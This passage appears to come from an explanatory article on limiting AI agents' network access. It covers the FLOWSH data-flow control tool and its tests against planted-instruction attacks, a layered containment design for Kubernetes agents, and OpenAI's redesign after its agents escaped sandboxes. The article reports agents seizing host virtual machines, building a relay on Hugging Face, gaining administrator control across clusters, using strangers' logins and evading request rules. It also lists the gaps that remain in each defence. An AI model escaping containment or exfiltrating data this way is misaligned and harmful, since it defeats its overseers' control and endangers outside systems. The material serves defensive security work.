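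While a command runs, a monitor in the operating system records the files it opens, and an inspecting proxy records the sites it contacts. Before forwarding a request, the proxy combines the labels of everything read so far. In the tests, it allowed the request if everything read was trusted or if the destination had permission to read the data. Otherwise, it blocked the request, and the agent could ask the user to approve another attempt.

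Suppose a user asks an agent to compare a confidential design with published research. The agent can download papers freely at first. One of them might contain planted instructions, so FLOWSH marks the papers as untrusted. Once the agent has also read the design, FLOWSH blocks requests to any site that isn't cleared to receive the design.

Kim and colleagues tested this with 19 attacks, on the harsh assumption that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once the planted text reached it. FLOWSH stopped all 40 attack runs without asking anyone for approval. A typical developer allowlist with some file protection stopped 36 of 39. The three successes were repeats of one attack that changed a protected settings file, so no data leaked past the allowlist. But the attacks that tried to steal data all sent it to the attacker's own server, which wasn't on the list. An attacker who used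 a permitted platform might well have succeeded.

The rules in these tests guard against planted instructions. They let an agent that has read only trusted material send confidential data anywhere, so they might not stop an agent that leaks data on its own initiative. Kim and colleagues say a stricter setting would catch such leaks but could require more approvals. The Terminal-Bench tests also treated package registries as trusted, even though anyone can publish to many of them.

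The team also acknowledges that FLOWSH gives a whole site one label, so it can't distinguish one GitHub project from another. FLOWSH doesn't support QUIC or programs that keep running in the background. Jobs took 17% to 34% longer with FLOWSH than in a sandbox with no effective limits.

The tests that allowed approvals assumed a perfect approver who refused every request an attack had influenced and accepted all others. Real users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic figures that Kim and colleagues cite. No one has tested whether people would decide better with the information FLOWSH can show them.

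### Layers, and OpenAI's redesign

Several imperfect defences can be strong together if they fail for different reasons. If two defences each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss about one in a hundred. If both rely on the same software, one flaw may defeat both. Each defence also has to cover every route, and OpenAI's network controls didn't cover the one through the package service.

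*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes seven layers of defence for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. It lets the agent contact only the model, a name-lookup service and a gateway, and the systems behind the gateway hold the credentials. An operator would still have to restrict the name lookups, because researchers have used such lookups to get data out of Claude Code and ChatGPT.

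Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how many attacks the design stops or how much it slows agents down. The design also relies on the gateway and the operating system beneath the agent being secure, but OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in a similarly placed service and in an operating system.

OpenAI began its redesign on 20 July by blocking all outgoing access from the research environment where the agents had run, and it later removed the package service from it. It is now reopening access to a small set of approved destinations. High-risk jobs may have no internet access, direct or through another service, except to a cached web service that some of them need.

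The exception matters because agents had used an earlier web cache in May to publish files and build a relay on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

High-risk jobs now run inside two independent layers of network control, one around each sandbox and another around the cluster of machines that runs the sandboxes. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox should meet a second barrier. That barrier matters because on 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machines hosting their sandboxes. Ten days later, agents created new connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. The new design also includes controls to stop a job from changing its own network boundary.

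OpenAI also wants to stop agents sooner, and is building a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of job, agent or task. Its monitors read agents' written reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. If the staff can't rule out a serious problem in another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Meeting both targets would mean a pause within about an hour of detection. That would be far too slow to stop a password from leaking, but it could limit a longer attack. In July, agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control across several clusters.

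OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But the company made that estimate knowing what the agents had done, and its staff had dismissed earlier warnings. The redesign has had little public testing. Parts of it, including the shutdown tool, were in development when OpenAI described them, and the company's plan to have its own models continuously attack the defences was at an early stage.

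### Do strict limits make agents useless?

An agent that can't reach anything can do little harm, but it may also get little work done. Kim and colleagues measured this trade-off on 17 office tasks, such as answering email and planning a week, and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, running each task three times. The attacks in the last column were all on office tasks.

| Set-up | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
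|---|---|---|---|
| No effective limits | 94.1% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Developer allowlist and some protected files | 76.5% | 64.8% | 7.7% |
| Package registries only, with read-only files | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0% |
| FLOWSH without approvals | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0% |
| FLOWSH with a perfect approver | 88.2% | 67.8% | 0% |

The 2.2% figure is weak evidence of how network limits affect an agent, because that set-up also stopped the agent's commands from saving files, which most command-line work requires.

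The developer allowlist is a fairer test. Terminal-Bench scores were 13 percentage points lower with it, compared with a drop of about 7 points under the strict rules in Davidovich and colleagues' benchmark. Neither team changed only the network limit, so the allowlist alone probably lowered scores by less than either figure.

The objection is stronger for office work, where agents failed under the allowlist mainly because it blocked sites they needed. Without approvals, FLOWSH completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public information, but only 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted and confidential data. With a perfect approver, it completed 21 of those 27.

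An operator can sometimes avoid that combination by splitting the job between two agents. One could research the web without access to confidential files, and the other could work on those files without internet access. Podala Narasimha cites the rule of thumb behind this approach, which is that serious harm usually requires an agent to have untrusted input, sensitive access and a way to communicate outside or change something, so removing any one of these limits the damage. The second agent might still read a planted instruction in the first one's notes, but it would have no direct way to send the files out.

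Strict limits are therefore practical for a coding job with known needs, but much less so for a general assistant that reads strangers' email and web pages while handling confidential documents. An operator who wants such an assistant has to accept either frequent approval requests or a higher risk of leaks.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Record against people evading censors | Record with agents | Remaining gap |
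|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the connection | Stopped nearly all ordinary circumvention in Iran, at a cost the state couldn't bear for long | Suits jobs that can install software first; OpenAI's agents got out through a connected service | Internal services and the link to the model |
| Withdrawal of the route by its provider | Ended domain fronting on the largest clouds | Anthropic closed one leak by checking logins to its own service | The operator can't require it |
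| TLS inspection | Failed in Kazakhstan, where browser makers rejected the certificates | Practical, because the operator controls the agent's machine | Data with its own encryption; harmful text that looks ordinary |
| Rules on each request | Rarely possible, because censors couldn't read the requests | OpenAI's agents got around one set within about two days | Data inside permitted requests; functions the operator doesn't know about |
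| Read-only mirrors | No close equivalent | OpenAI's package service failed, but agents could write to it and it could reach the internet | Flaws in the mirror's software; missing or malicious packages |
| Credentials outside the sandbox and separate accounts | No close equivalent | Keep the operator's passwords from the agent; OpenAI's agents also used strangers' logins | Misuse of access the agent needs |
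| Tracking which data may leave | No close equivalent | Stopped all 40 attack runs in one test without approvals | Leaks without an attacker, under the rules tested; mistakes by human approvers |
| Traffic detection and volume limits | Detected many tunnels, often with too many false alarms | Volume limits suit very large secrets such as model weights | Passwords and other short messages |
| Independent layers | China combined traffic filters with probes of suspected servers | OpenAI's redesign has had little public testing | Flaws that several layers share; slow human response |
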